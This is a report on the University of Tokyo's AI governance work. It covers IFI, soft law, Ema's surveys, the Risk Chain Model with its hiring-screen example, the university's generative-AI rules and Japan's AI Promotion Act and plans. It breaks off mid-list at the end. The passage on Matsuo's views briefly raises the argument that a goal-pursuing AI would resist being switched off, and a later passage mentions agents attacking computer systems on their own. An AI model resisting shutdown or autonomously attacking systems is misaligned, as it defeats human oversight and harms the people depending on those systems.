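# The University of Tokyo's work on AI governance and its membership of the AI Alliance

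## Who works on AI and its governance at the University of Tokyo

Several researchers at the University of Tokyo, a national university founded in 1877, have helped shape Japan's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). AI governance means the laws, standards, guidelines and oversight a society uses to steer how people build and use AI. The university has no single institute for it. Policy scholars, many of them connected with the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI), study AI's effects on society, design ways to assess AI services and write recommendations. Engineers build the systems. The best known of them is Yutaka Matsuo, whose laboratory in the Graduate School of Engineering (the Matsuo Lab, now officially the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory) trains language models and teaches AI. In December 2023 the university became a founding member of the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched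 to promote open AI development.

The division between those who work on AI and those who work on its governance is real but not strict. Matsuo, an engineer, chaired the ethics committee of Japan's main AI society and later the government's expert council on AI. Arisa Ema, a social scientist, was a member of both.

### The Institute for Future Initiatives

The university created IFI in April 2019 by merging the Policy Alternatives Research Institute (PARI) and a centre for sustainability science known as IR3S. According to its 2023 brochure, *Creating a Sustainable Future Society*, IFI's mission is to make policy recommendations on the problems of future society and to do the research behind them with government, industry and citizens. Much of its agenda comes from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. In April 2023 IFI cut its research divisions from seven to four: Global Governance,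 Co-creation of Communities, Innovation and Governance, and a division for collaborative and sponsored research. Small units within the divisions do the research.

AI is a minor part of this work, and IFI's brochure describes the institute's four divisions without mentioning it. The AI Governance Project has its own office at IFI. Its subject is closest to that of the Innovation and Governance division, which covers the ethical, legal and social issues that new technologies raise, but the University of Tokyo's page on the *AI Governance Project* places it under IFI as a whole, without naming a division. The project aims to give companies, officials and academics in Japan and abroad a place to discuss such issues, and it works through study groups. One group, run jointly by the university and the consulting firm Deloitte Tohmatsu, examines real AI services with the Risk Chain Model, a method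 for tracing and controlling a service's risks. Another runs seminars on medical AI for physicians, developers and policymakers, together with Keio University's AI Medical Center and the editors of the medical company M3. The list of groups may be out of date, because the university's page still lists Ema as an IFI professor, a post she has not held since 2023.

### Technology assessment and soft law

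Much of the thinking behind IFI's AI work comes from Hideaki Shiroyama, a scholar of public administration. He directed PARI from 2010 to 2014 and, according to the University of Tokyo's profile *城山 英明*, became deputy director of IFI in 2019. Two concepts from public administration recur throughout the university's work on AI.

Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects on society to inform decisions about it. In *テクノロジーアセスメント及びリスクアセスメントの枠組みと体制* ("Frameworks and Systems for Technology Assessment and Risk Assessment"), a set of slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Shiroyama calls for an independent assessor who examines benefits as well as harms and reports to citizens, politicians and officials. He distinguishes this from risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size and needs data such as disease records or animal experiments.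 New AI services often have no comparable data, and some effects are hard to place on a scale of harm. Automation that removes jobs, for example, is a loss for some people and a gain for others. Shiroyama points out that a society may reject a technology with large total benefits if they go to only a few people.

The slides cite the Fukushima nuclear accident as a warning. In 2002 a civil engineering panel published a method for estimating tsunami heights at nuclear plants that started from the largest tsunami on record. A few months later a government earthquake committee pointed out that earthquakes larger than the recorded ones could happen along the plate boundary. Tsunami specialists came to stress how uncertain their forecasts were, but that sense of uncertainty never reached the people in charge of nuclear safety. Applied to AI, the lesson would be that an assessment has to give whoever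 approves a system's use the developers' doubts about it as well as their best estimate.

In *Activities without Institutionalization*, Shiroyama, Yoshizawa and colleagues found that Japan had carried out many assessments and similar exercises in food, healthcare, energy and technology strategy, but had never established a permanent institution for them. PARI, which no longer exists, used its *Policy + alt* series to propose options for creating one.

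Soft law means guidelines and principles that steer conduct without legal penalties. Shiroyama argues for it in *新興技術ガバナンスの構造* (2023) ("Governance Structure of Emerging Technologies"), starting from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when too little is known about its effects, but by the time they are clear it is too late to change much. Shiroyama concludes that governments should detect problems as early as they can and apply what they learn to how people use the technology, and that guidelines suit this better than statutes because they are quick to revise. He also says that soft law lacks compulsion, settled legitimacy, predictability and transparency.

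His second step concerns how new AI rules fit with existing laws. Food, medicine and transport each have their own binding safety laws. Because AI is used in all of these fields, a binding law on AI in general can clash with those laws. He considers non-binding rules for AI in general, on top of binding rules for each sector, a realistic way to limit such clashes. When he wrote, the United States and Japan were doing roughly this, while the European Union had proposed a binding regulation across all sectors.

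For AI, this means that medical law governs a diagnostic program and a voluntary guideline covers the rest. The arrangement looks weakest for something like a general-purpose chatbot, which belongs to no single sector. Shiroyama partly concedes this difficulty. He suspects that general-purpose technologies are making the cross-sector approach more important, yet under his scheme cross-sector rules have the least force. He looks to incident reports, audits and training to put principles into practice, and leaves open whether voluntary incident reporting will work.

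From 2018 to 2022 Shiroyama led *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, a state-funded project with a budget of about 34 million yen. Ema was one of the co-investigators. The project's results included the Risk Chain Model.

### Arisa Ema and the study of acceptable AI

Ema works in science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Her 2012 doctorate was on public attitudes to surveillance technologies. At a public discussion in May 2017, reported by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, she argued that people who expect AI to solve social problems and people who expect it to create them are both right, because technology and society affect each other, and so people first need to decide what kind of society they want. She also distinguished three things that are often all called ethics: the conduct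 of researchers, the principles and social effects of AI, and whether a machine itself can act morally.

Bias is an example of why Ema does not leave these matters to engineers. In her 2025 lecture *人工知能（AI）と私たちの社会* ("Artificial Intelligence and Our Society"), she explains that machine learning relies on statistics and so assumes that the future will resemble the past. It therefore reproduces past discrimination. One of her examples is a hiring system, later abandoned by its developers, that marked applicants down for words associated with women.

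Ema joined IFI when it opened in 2019. According to her website, she moved to Tokyo College, an institute for advanced study within the same university, in November 2023. She was still there in February 2025. Her publications on AI governance can list either affiliation.

In 2014, Arisa Ema co-founded the Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility study group (AIR), which the World Economic Forum's profile, *Arisa Ema*, describes as a group on emerging issues between AI and society. Its best-documented work is a survey it ran with a social-technology institute of the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The survey avoided the word "AI" and asked how people and "intelligent machines and systems" should share the work in 2025, then ten years off. Most earlier surveys had asked experts or the public when machines would match human beings.

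Ema describes the survey's design in *人と機械の関係性* ("Relationships between Humans and Machines"). The first round, in December 2015, reached researchers, policymakers and science fiction writers through mailing lists, Facebook groups and leaflets. After the team removed 21 people it could not classify, 801 remained, including 110 AI researchers and 45 people in fiction and other creative work. A survey company added 500 members of the public. A second round in February 2016 brought in another 500 people from corporate AI research, law, government and think tanks, the media and religion. For each of eight activities, respondents chose between humans alone, humans using machines, machines under human supervision, and machines almost alone, or answered that they did not know.

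Respondents were most willing to hand over driving, disaster prevention and military activities to machines. They wanted people to keep creative work and life decisions such as marriage or a job. They disagreed most about driving. About 10% of the public would leave it almost wholly to machines, compared with about 40% of the AI researchers and the creative group. Ema, Akiya and colleagues (2016), in *Automated driving, nursing, disaster prevention*, take the pattern to mean that people accept machines more readily for decisions society has to make together than for personal choices.

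Another possible explanation is that the pattern follows how dangerous human error is in each activity. Respondents who favoured machines often gave fewer mistakes or greater reliability as their reason, although some who wanted humans alone gave the same reasons. The specialists in the first round chose to take part, and the creative group was small, so the gaps between groups are better evidence than the exact percentages. The survey still gives solid grounds for AIR's premise that AI researchers should not speak for everybody else.

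### The ethics committee of Japan's AI society

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up its ethics committee in 2014 after critics called the cover of its journal sexist. The cover showed a humanoid robot in the form of a young woman, a maid with a broom in one hand and a book in the other. James Wright, in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), credits Ema with persuading the society to act. In June 2016 the committee listed nine members, three of them from the University of Tokyo: Matsuo, Ema and the engineer Koichi Hori. Hori argued in his essay *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be* (2016) that AI should be a tool that amplifies people's intellectual work and should not replace people.

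The committee drafted a code in the first half of 2016, took comments at the society's annual meeting and online, and published nine articles in February 2017. Most articles in the text adopted by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2017) bind researchers to general duties such as respect for privacy, fairness and honesty about technical limits. Article 7 also requires members to verify the effects of what they build and warn the public of any danger they find, and it states that nobody may suffer for reporting misuse. Article 9 is unusual because it applies the same rules to AI itself, as a condition of its becoming "a member or a quasi-member of society".

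In his statement as chair, Matsuo (2017) presented Article 9 as a way to prompt debate about what it would mean for a machine to belong to society or comply with a code. He said the society had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against the guidelines, but would consider doing so if most members and the public wanted it. The purpose was dialogue, and he quoted with approval a panellist's remark that the public should first learn that researchers "are not mad scientists".

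Wright finds this damning because a scandal about sexism led to a text that never mentions sexism, and because the committee treated the public's worry as a failure of communication. He is right on the first point, since Article 4 mentions discrimination only in general, as something that the use of AI may add to society. The second is a little harsh, because Article 7 gives members a duty to warn, although nobody checks that they do so and the duty therefore depends on their goodwill. His larger charge is that Japan has practised "ethics-washing" on a national scale. He directs it at the government's later AI principles and bases it on official documents and interviews with three experts who had helped to write such principles. Part of his case draws on a 2021 article co-written by Ema, who had pushed for the committee but became one of the sharper critics of its approach. The article criticises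 the Japanese habit of adding ethics after the engineers have finished.

### Other researchers and centres

Yasuo Kuniyoshi heads the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center, which focuses more on the science of intelligence than on its regulation. He still held the post in November 2026, when he gave a lecture that Moriyama reports in *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* (2026) ("Can 'Humanity' and 'Morality' Dwell in AI?"). Kuniyoshi thinks Japan has little chance of competing with the United States and China on data and computing power. He wants it to work instead on robots whose intelligence grows out of having a body and developing as a child does, and on giving them something like humanity.

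Masashi Sugiyama is a Tokyo computer scientist who became director of the RIKEN research institute's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project in 2016. He works on making machine learning reliable when the training data are poor. Programs usually learn from correctly labelled examples, but labels are often noisy (some are wrong) or weak (they carry only part of the information). For example, a hospital may have confirmed cases of a disease and many unexamined records. Given a rough estimate of the share of true cases among the unexamined records, a program can measure its error on all those records, subtract the part that the true cases contribute, and so learn to recognise healthy patients without any confirmed examples of them.

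Hiroshi Nakagawa, formerly a professor at the university's Information Technology Center, studied how organisations can analyse personal data without exposing the people it describes, and later turned to the ethics of AI. In March 2022 he was leading a RIKEN team on the use of AI in society and the law. The team belonged to a group whose director, Hasida (2022), wrote in *社会における人工知能研究グループの活動紹介* ("Activities of the Artificial Intelligence in Society Research Group") that its task was to understand and improve the relation between AI and society, not to develop AI.

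The Beyond AI initiative is a joint research venture between the university and the technology company SoftBank. It began in 2020, with SoftBank planning to contribute up to 20 billion yen over ten years for basic research and turning the results into businesses. As part of the initiative, the university opened the B'AI Global Forum, which focused on gender equality and minority rights in an AI society. The society's guidelines had left out these topics three years earlier.

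## Assessing an AI service and setting rules for its use

By 2020 a Japanese company that wanted to offer a trustworthy AI service could choose among many published principles and checklists. One checklist, a trial version from the European Commission's expert group, had 129 questions. Ema and Takashi Matsumoto, who worked both at IFI and at the audit firm Deloitte Tohmatsu, thought a single list would not suit every service, so in June 2020 they proposed the Risk Chain Model.

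### The case against a single checklist

Different AI services have different risks. A company that screens job applicants has to worry most about fairness, while one that inspects infrastructure from photographs needs a system that works on images unlike those it was trained on. If both work through the same questions, they may miss their most important risks and spend so much on checking that the AI is no longer worth the money. The published lists also define terms differently. In Japan's guideline, "transparency" covers tracing and explaining a decision, the Commission's experts add communication, and Singapore treats explainability as a separate item.

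Ema and Matsumoto also doubted that anyone could make a service safe by working on the AI model alone. An unfair result can come from skewed data, the algorithm or the person who reads the output. Google and Facebook can work on all of these because they collect the data, build the model and run the service themselves. In Japan, different firms often do these jobs, so they need a common way to discuss risks that no single firm can fix.

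The remedy comes partly from auditing. A company guards against invented sales by checking the customer's credit when it takes an order, the existence of the goods when it ships them, the customer's acceptance when it sends the bill, and the unpaid balance when it collects the money. A fake sale can get past any one of these checks but is less likely to get past all four.

One advantage of checklists is missing from this argument: a company cannot easily leave an awkward question out of a checklist that somebody else wrote. The Risk Chain Model keeps a little of that advantage, because Ema and Matsumoto drew its components from ten existing guidelines and want teams to consult such guidelines when they look for risks.

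### Three layers and five steps

The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide Ver 1.0* (2021) divides every AI service into three layers. The AI system layer consists of the prediction model, its data, and the software and computers around them. The service provider layer covers the code of conduct and operations of the organisation that runs the service, and its communication with users. The user layer covers what the people who work with the AI's output understand, what they do and what their situation allows.

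The layers contain 38 components, such as accuracy, fairness and user ability. Sorting them by layer makes it clearer who has to act. For example, developers have to make a model output the reasons for its decisions (interpretability), and the provider has to explain those reasons in words users can follow (understandability).

A team assesses a service in five steps. It defines the service's values and objectives, finds the scenarios that threaten them, draws a risk chain for each important scenario, chooses controls along the chain, and assigns roles. IFI recommends doing this during a trial or while developers are still building the service, and putting the necessary controls in place before anyone relies on it. If the team starts very early, it has to guess how people will use the service, but the data and the model may be hard to change if it starts late. The team should repeat the assessment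 from time to time because markets and laws change.

**Define values and objectives.** The guide's worked example is a fictional global firm, Company A, whose AI reads job application forms, predicts whether each applicant should pass, and highlights the words that influenced the prediction. A recruiter takes this into account and decides, and the head of personnel approves the decision. Company A's objectives are to maintain and improve the quality of its hiring, cut recruitment costs, serve the other companies in its group, and recruit fairly. Objectives can conflict, so the company has to prioritize them.

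Teams can easily leave the benefits vague at this point, which makes it impossible to judge whether a risk is worth taking. At a December 2022 event described in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー Risk Chain Model to Practice* ("Webinar on Applications of the Risk Chain Model"), a panellist from a digital literacy council complained that the method examines risks closely but does little to spell out the AI's benefits. Matsumoto agreed that a team should specify who benefits, on what budget and over how many years.

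**Find risk scenarios.** The guide lists sixteen for Company A. Eight threaten the quality of hiring:

- The company cannot judge performance correctly for each type of job (scenario R001).
- The model's predictions get worse over time.
- A tiny change, such as a punctuation mark, alters the result.
- An application containing false statements passes.
- Recruiters rely too heavily on the AI.
- Recruiters feed inaccurate results back to it.
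- The company starts to look for different kinds of people.
- A new occupation appears for which the model cannot predict well.

One scenario, excessive running costs, threatens the savings. Two concern the group: its companies differ too much for the AI to work well, or nobody improves a failing model in time. The other five threaten fair and responsible recruitment. They are a recruiter who works out which phrases get people through and leaks them, unfair predictions for a particular group, use of the AI's decisions for other purposes, a leaked prediction that damages someone's reputation, and a leak of private data. (The guide's description of the last one repeats R001's by mistake.)

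Ema and Matsumoto want people from technical, legal and sales departments to write the scenarios together, using real incidents as well as guidelines. The group then ranks the scenarios by impact and likelihood. New services seldom have a record of failures, so the likelihoods are mostly guesses. A team can therefore rank an awkward scenario lower by calling it improbable.

To draw the chain, the team picks the components that contribute to a scenario and joins them in the order in which the problem would develop. The chain can branch or start in any layer. Ema and Matsumoto's 2020 example, about unfair predictions, sorts the causes by whether they stop people from preventing the problem, noticing it or responding to it. Skewed data and a biased algorithm come under prevention. Missing records and a provider that does not tell recruiters about known biases come under detection, and recruiters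 who trust the AI too much come under response. The resulting chain has eleven components. It shows only what the team believes about causes, so it will leave out any cause that nobody thought of.

**Choosing controls.** A control is any measure that reduces a risk at one component, and not every component needs one. Some controls are impractical because the data for a group do not exist, the model is too complex, or users cannot acquire the skill to check it. The team should therefore prefer controls that reduce the risk a lot, are easy to manage and are worth their cost. The danger is that a team will use cost as an excuse to skip a control it needs.

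One control in the fairness example removes sex and nationality from the model's inputs. This alone would not have fixed the abandoned hiring system that marked down words associated with women, because a model can infer sex from other words. Another control in the same chain saves the results for each group so that someone can compare them, which could have exposed the problem.

Finally, the team assigns roles by gathering the controls from all the chains and listing them by department, outside contractor and user. At Company A, top management approves the controls, the legal department runs a reporting desk and individual recruiters make the final decision.

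### What a 70% target can hide

R001, the risk that Company A cannot judge the AI's performance correctly for each type of job, has nine controls. Four apply to the AI system, four to the provider and one to the user.

| Order | Control | Layer | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set a suitable performance target for each type of job | Provider | Human resources (HR) departments of Company A and the group company |
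| 2 | Set up an organisation that can develop a model for each type of job | Provider | HR department of Company A |
| 3 | Provide computing environments for several models | AI system | IT department |
| 4 | Gather enough training data for each type of job | AI system | AI development department |
| 5 | Develop a sufficiently good model for each type of job | AI system | AI development department |
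| 6 | Feed the actual pass and fail results back | User | Recruiter in the group company |
| 7 | Store usage logs | AI system | IT department |
| 8 | Check the performance of each model | Provider | HR departments of Company A and the group company |
| 9 | Retrain the models | Provider | HR department of Company A |

Only two of these controls, developing the models and retraining them, change the prediction model itself. The HR departments begin the chain of controls by deciding what counts as good enough, and later check whether the models meet that standard. It would therefore be sensible for Company A to have its internal auditors review both the standard and the check.

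The controls also depend on one another. If recruiters do not enter the results, the HR departments have little to check the models against, and retraining can make the models worse. This dependence weakens the comparison with layers of defence, which works best when the layers fail independently. The guide has no method for estimating the risk that remains with all nine controls in place.

Company A measures performance by precision, the share of applicants passed by the AI who receive an offer after an interview. Its target is 70%. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the AI passes 200 and 140 of those get offers. Precision is 70%, which meets the target. But suppose 150 of the 200 applied for sales jobs and 120 of them got offers, while the other 50 applied for engineering jobs and 20 got offers. Precision is then 80% for sales and only 40% for engineering. This is the problem in R001, and separate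 targets for each type of job would reveal it.

Separate targets would not show how many suitable people the AI turned away. This is usually measured by recall, the share of suitable applicants whom the AI passes. The guide defines recall differently, and anyone applying the guide should use the standard definition. In the illustration, precision is 70% whether the AI rejected 20 suitable people or 200, but recall is 87.5% (140 out of 160) in the first case and 41% (140 out of 340) in the second.

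IFI chose precision because Company A has too little data to measure recall. This is realistic, since companies seldom interview people they have screened out, but Company A could interview a random sample of them. Interviewing 100 of the 800 rejected applicants in the illustration should identify two or three suitable people if the AI missed 20 in all, and about 25 if it missed 200. None of the nine controls explicitly requires such a test.

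The rule for updating the model has a similar weakness. Company A retrains the model daily and puts the new version into use if it gets at least 70% of test cases right. If only 160 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a model that rejects everybody is right 84% of the time and would pass.

### The people whom the AI judges

In the recruitment example, the user is the recruiter. The chart of roles lists the applicant only as a provider of data, with no task and no way to object. This matters more in another fictional case, from the Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデル(RCModel)ケース検討事例* ("Risk Chain Model Case Study"), in which an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

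The AI gives each defendant a score on a ten-point scale, based on criminal records and a questionnaire about topics such as work, education and family. Prosecutors and lay judges consult the score when they consider a sentence or parole, and police and probation officers can also see it. The target is that 75% of the people rated as high risk reoffend, so the system could meet it even if a quarter of them never commit another crime.

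The case has thirteen scenarios and divides the controls among the developer, the court administration and the users. For wrong predictions, the developer corrects the data and records the results, the court administration explains how accurate the AI is, and users attend study sessions and make the final decision. Another scenario covers unfair treatment by race or sex. But the scenario in which the AI rates everyone too harshly falls under the objective of reducing officials' workload, and the harm it describes is extra work for officials. In another, defendants give false answers to lower their scores. Defendants have no role in the controls, not even a right to see and correct their own data, and nothing in the three layers would prompt a team to add one, though it could.

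### Evidence that the method works

Most of the evidence shows that people can apply the method to many kinds of service. *Classification of "Values and objectives" and "Risk scenario" of AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2021) used it to classify the objectives and risks of 30 use cases in discussions with experts. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group* has published eleven fictional cases, including a cancer diagnosis system, a driverless bus and an unstaffed shop. These cases can show that the vocabulary fits very different services, but no real service depended on the controls.

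The training programme with the electronics company NEC was more practical. *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (Hirohiko Ito and Chihiro Ito, 2024) describes four workshops between April and July 2022 for four students at NEC's AI academy. Two of the students worked at banks and designed controls for a hypothetical AI that screens home loans. The other two came from the air-conditioner maker Daikin and chose a hypothetical system that predicts breakdowns. In one of their scenarios, a local heatwave skews the predictions and draws too many repair staff to one area. Their controls included comparing the forecast with past abnormal weather and having a manual procedure ready.

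NEC evaluated the programme by interviewing the students and their mentors, who said it had helped them notice risks they would otherwise have missed. According to IFI, one of the bankers, who had no background in data science, came to see that data scientists could not manage the risks alone. The Daikin pair found that repair staff and maintenance staff, both "users" in the model, knew different things, and one of the pair wanted AI developers in the discussion as well. Hirohiko Ito asked how far a business could realistically take such an analysis.

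The opinions of four students and their mentors are decent evidence that the method helps people talk to each other, but not that it makes services safer. Testing that would require following real services after launch and comparing failures in those that used the method with failures in similar ones that did not. No study appears to have done this. An easier test would be to give two groups the same service to assess, one using a checklist and the other using the Risk Chain Model, and see which group finds more of the faults that the organisers already know about.

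IFI does not appear to have revised the method for generative AI, which produces text or images, or for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The study group still offers version 1.0 of the guide, and its latest cases date from April 2022, before ChatGPT. The basic idea would still apply, but parts of the method need to change. A general chatbot has no single purpose to base scenarios on, and a provider that rents a model from another company cannot rebalance the model's training data. Many of the published controls also rely on a person to make the final decision, but an agent may act before that person decides.

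### The university's own rules for generative AI

The university soon had to make its own rules for such a tool. *Establishing University-wide Infrastructures for Generative AI Utilization at The University of Tokyo*, by Tamatsukuri, Shibayama and colleagues, describes how a project group began meeting weekly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The group worried that fear of the technology would stop people from using it. On 3 April 2023, in time for the new academic year, executive vice president Kunihiro Ohta published a message that recognised the dangers but favoured use. More detailed guidance followed within two months.

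For teachers, the University of Tokyo's *Policy on the use of AI tools in classes (ver. 1.0)* (2023) rejected a uniform ban and left the decision to them, class by class and assignment by assignment. It advised them to:

- try their past assignments on the tools, though not confidential exam questions
- tell students clearly what they may do and why
- consider short tasks in class, or tasks that emphasise how students reach an answer
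- avoid relying heavily on programs that claim to detect AI-written text, whose verdicts are not sufficient evidence of misconduct.

The University of Tokyo's *Notification to Students on the Use of AI Tools in Classes* (2023) required students to follow each teacher's rules and prohibited them from submitting AI-generated text as their own. Students also had to check the output for errors and bias, and could not enter confidential or personal information or unpublished research into AI tools.

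Because the university did not control the models, teachers and students had to carry out nearly all of these measures. Neither document mentions the Risk Chain Model or ranks the risks. Leaving the choice to teachers makes sense because an essay and a programming exercise train different skills, but a student may face a different rule in every course. Teachers also cannot easily enforce the ban on passing off AI text as one's own, so the policy relies heavily on how well they redesign their assignments.

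The university had more control over which tools it provided. It built its own chat system on a paid OpenAI service whose terms ruled out training on what people typed in. About 30 administrative staff tried it from June 2023, and the university opened it to students and teachers that October. It did this partly because grades in the first two years help decide which department a student can enter, and it did not want those grades to depend on who could pay for better AI.

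About 3,000 people registered, but weekly use peaked at just over 500 in late November and then gradually fell to between 200 and 400. Some people may have preferred other services. The university later moved most users to Microsoft Copilot. A separate tool for searching internal documents gave wrong answers so often that, in September 2024, Tamatsukuri and colleagues judged it not yet fit for practical use.

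The University of Tokyo's classroom guidance has changed less than the AI tools it offers. The university added security guidelines in March 2024, and by March 2026 it offered both Copilot and Google's Gemini to everyone, but it still listed the 2023 texts, both marked version 1.0. Its *授業を受ける際の注意点について〈2026Ｓ〉* (2026) ("Points to Note When Taking Classes"), written for students in their first two years, also refers them to the May 2023 notice.

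The University of Tokyo has become firmer with teachers about AI. In the announcement of its *Second Workshop* (2026) on AI and education, held that September, the organisers wrote that ignoring AI was "no longer an option" for faculty, because students use it whatever their teachers think. The university's 2023 policy had only advised teachers to state a rule for each assignment. On 28 September 2026, it announced that a "Permitted AI Use" setting would become compulsory for assignments in UTOL, its online course system.

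## Advising governments on AI

The Risk Chain Model leaves companies to decide what to do about a risk, and Japan's AI law leaves most such decisions to them too. University of Tokyo researchers sat on the committees that prepared the law, but this does not prove they influenced it. The evidence is stronger when a government adopts something a researcher had proposed, and stronger still if nobody else had proposed it first. Few of the university's proposals provide such evidence.

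### From principles to the AI Strategy Council

In 2016 Japan chaired the G7, a group of seven large democracies, and presented draft principles for AI development to the other members. Osamu Sudoh, then a professor at the university, chaired the expert conference on the subject at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He also chaired the Cabinet Office council that wrote the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* of March 2019, and Ema was a member. Ministries worked on guidelines for putting such principles into practice over the next few years, according to a timeline by CSIS (2025), a think tank in Washington.

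The ruling Liberal Democratic Party took up AI after ChatGPT appeared, and Matsuo advised it on its first AI white paper, published in spring 2023. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) counts the AI Strategy Council, set up in May 2023, and the later AI Promotion Act among the party's successes. The party has an obvious reason to claim both, and the council was not entirely new, since the government created it by reorganising an earlier one, according to JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023).

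Matsuo chaired the AI Strategy Council, and two of its other seven members, Ema and the engineer Yoshihiro Kawahara, also came from the university. The council's *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023) ("Tentative Summary of AI Issues") covers seven risks: leaks of confidential or personal data, crime, disinformation, cyberattacks, harm to education, copyright infringement and unemployment. The members wanted the government to apply existing law first and consider new measures only where that law fell short.

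The council also counted failure to use AI as a risk, because Japan could become less productive and foreign suppliers could cut it off. It asked the government to pay for computing power and data, and to expect more openness from the developers it supported. The council's list of risks does not include people losing control of an AI system. An annex on the debate abroad mentions the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, but the council did not discuss the letter's argument.

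### A law without penalties

For a while Japan seemed to be heading for binding rules. In an article carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), the legal scholar Hiroki Habuka writes that a party concept paper in February 2024 and a Cabinet Office white paper that May both recommended regulating large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other services run on. The government then set up the AI Institutional Study Group, again under Matsuo. Its interim report of February 2025 favoured relying on existing laws and voluntary measures wherever possible.

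As chair, Matsuo shares responsibility for that result, but he may not have caused it, since the United States had also turned against AI regulation by then.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025) gives these duties:

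| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| National government | Adopt a basic plan, issue guidelines that follow international norms, study cases of harm, and give guidance and advice |
| Local governments | Adopt measures suited to their areas |
| Universities and research institutes | Try to do AI research, spread the results, train people and cooperate with government measures |
| Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Try to use AI to work better and create industries; cooperate with government measures |
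| Citizens | Try to learn about AI and cooperate with government measures |

Only businesses "must" cooperate, while the others have to "endeavor" to. The government must also respect the independence of university researchers. The Act contains no fines, bans or licences. If a company misuses AI, the government can investigate and advise it under Article 16, but the Act specifies no consequence for ignoring the advice. Other laws, including those on privacy, copyright and fraud, still apply with their own penalties.

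### Matsuo and Ema on the Expert Panel

The Act requires a basic plan for AI, and the government appointed the AI Strategy Expert Panel to advise on it. The Cabinet Office's minutes of the panel's first meeting (2025), on 19 September, list sixteen members, who elected Matsuo as chair. The panel included all eight members of the old council, so the university again had three: Matsuo, Ema and Kawahara.

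At that meeting Ema asked for the plan to mention the dignity of each person, because AI can help people live independently as well as relieve labour shortages. She warned that biased systems could make life worse for already disadvantaged people. The draft's goal was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and she wanted to add the word "trustworthy". She thought Japan had earned trust abroad by mediating between American enthusiasm for innovation and European regulation. She also wanted an open debate on military uses of AI, which Japan had hardly discussed.

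Matsuo thought Japan could compete with the world if it had the right strategy, and said the time had come for a *hanten kōsei*, or counteroffensive. The minister had used the same expression when opening the meeting. In November, according to the minutes of the second meeting, Ema objected to the expression because foreigners might misunderstand it.

She also opposed simple targets for how many people use AI. She argued that organisations would adopt AI just to meet the target, whereas a target for the number of practical examples they share would help others get started. In the April 2026 minutes of the fourth meeting, she argued that companies hesitate to go beyond trials partly because of ethical and cultural questions that have no single answer. She wanted philosophers and anthropologists to work on these questions with engineers, as she said they do in the European Union and Singapore.

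The cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025 and was already revising it by the spring. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from July, gives much more attention to AI agents. It also makes it possible to check what became of several proposals:

| Proposal | Others who supported the idea | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention individual dignity (Ema) | The government's 2019 principles already included human dignity | The second plan mentions it |
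| Add "trustworthy" to the national aim (Ema) | G7 leaders had made trustworthy AI a shared goal in 2023 | The plan uses "Trustworthy AI" throughout, but the aim is still to be "the most AI-friendly country in the world" |
| Drop "counteroffensive" (Ema) | Yuko Harayama, another panel member | The English translation has "recovery push", apparently for the same expression |
| Encourage investors to reward responsible companies (Ema) | Miho Naganuma of NEC wanted credit for companies that report voluntarily | The plan's list of governance measures does not include it |
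| Set up six working groups (Matsuo) | Nobody on the panel objected | The panel agreed the same day |

Ema's successes concern ideas that the government already accepted. Matsuo's working groups had a clearer influence. The group on human capabilities broke human agency down into components, and the second plan lists such components, including judgment, accountability and the ability to set goals. The plan also sorts AI workers into five types, and Kawahara had referred to five types in April when he called for more support for people who know both AI and another field. However, the groups' members did this work, and Matsuo created the setting for it.

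He can also reach the government through the Liberal Democratic Party, which he briefed on national AI strategy in February 2026 while it was preparing its new white paper. When ministers receive advice through both the party and the panel, it is hard to tell which one it came from.

### Matsuo on risk and Japan's prospects

In his 2015 book *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will AI Surpass Humans?"), Matsuo treated a machine takeover as a fantasy, at least for the time being. Living things have evolved a drive to survive and reproduce, and he saw no reason for an intelligent machine to have one. The usual objection is that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running. Matsuo worried more that a few companies would monopolise the technology.

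His later public statements are mostly about balance. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), he placed Japan in "the middle ground" between countries that promote AI and those that lean towards regulation. In November 2025 he told the Expert Panel that AI was central to Japan's economic growth but called for great care and responsibility. He thought Japan had made the best moves available so far and now needed a more focused strategy.

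By April he was considering three questions about that strategy: how Japan should deal with the United States, middle powers and developing countries; what it expected of each group at home, from students to banks; and how laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies should fit together. The list is useful, but he did not tell the panel which decisions he would make. He is more hopeful than Kuniyoshi about Japan's ability to compete.

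The official view of risk has changed more than Matsuo's published remarks to the panel have. The second plan warns of chains of malfunctions that cause large-scale failures, and of agents that find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them on their own. Neither was among the seven risks listed in 2023, although the council did expect AI to help human attackers.

### The recommendations to the G7

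IFI tried to influence other governments as well. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023) came out in March, two months before Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima. Ema edited it. IFI asked the G7 to uphold human rights and democratic values, and to respect the laws and customs of the places and fields in which people use AI. It also proposed four kinds of joint action:

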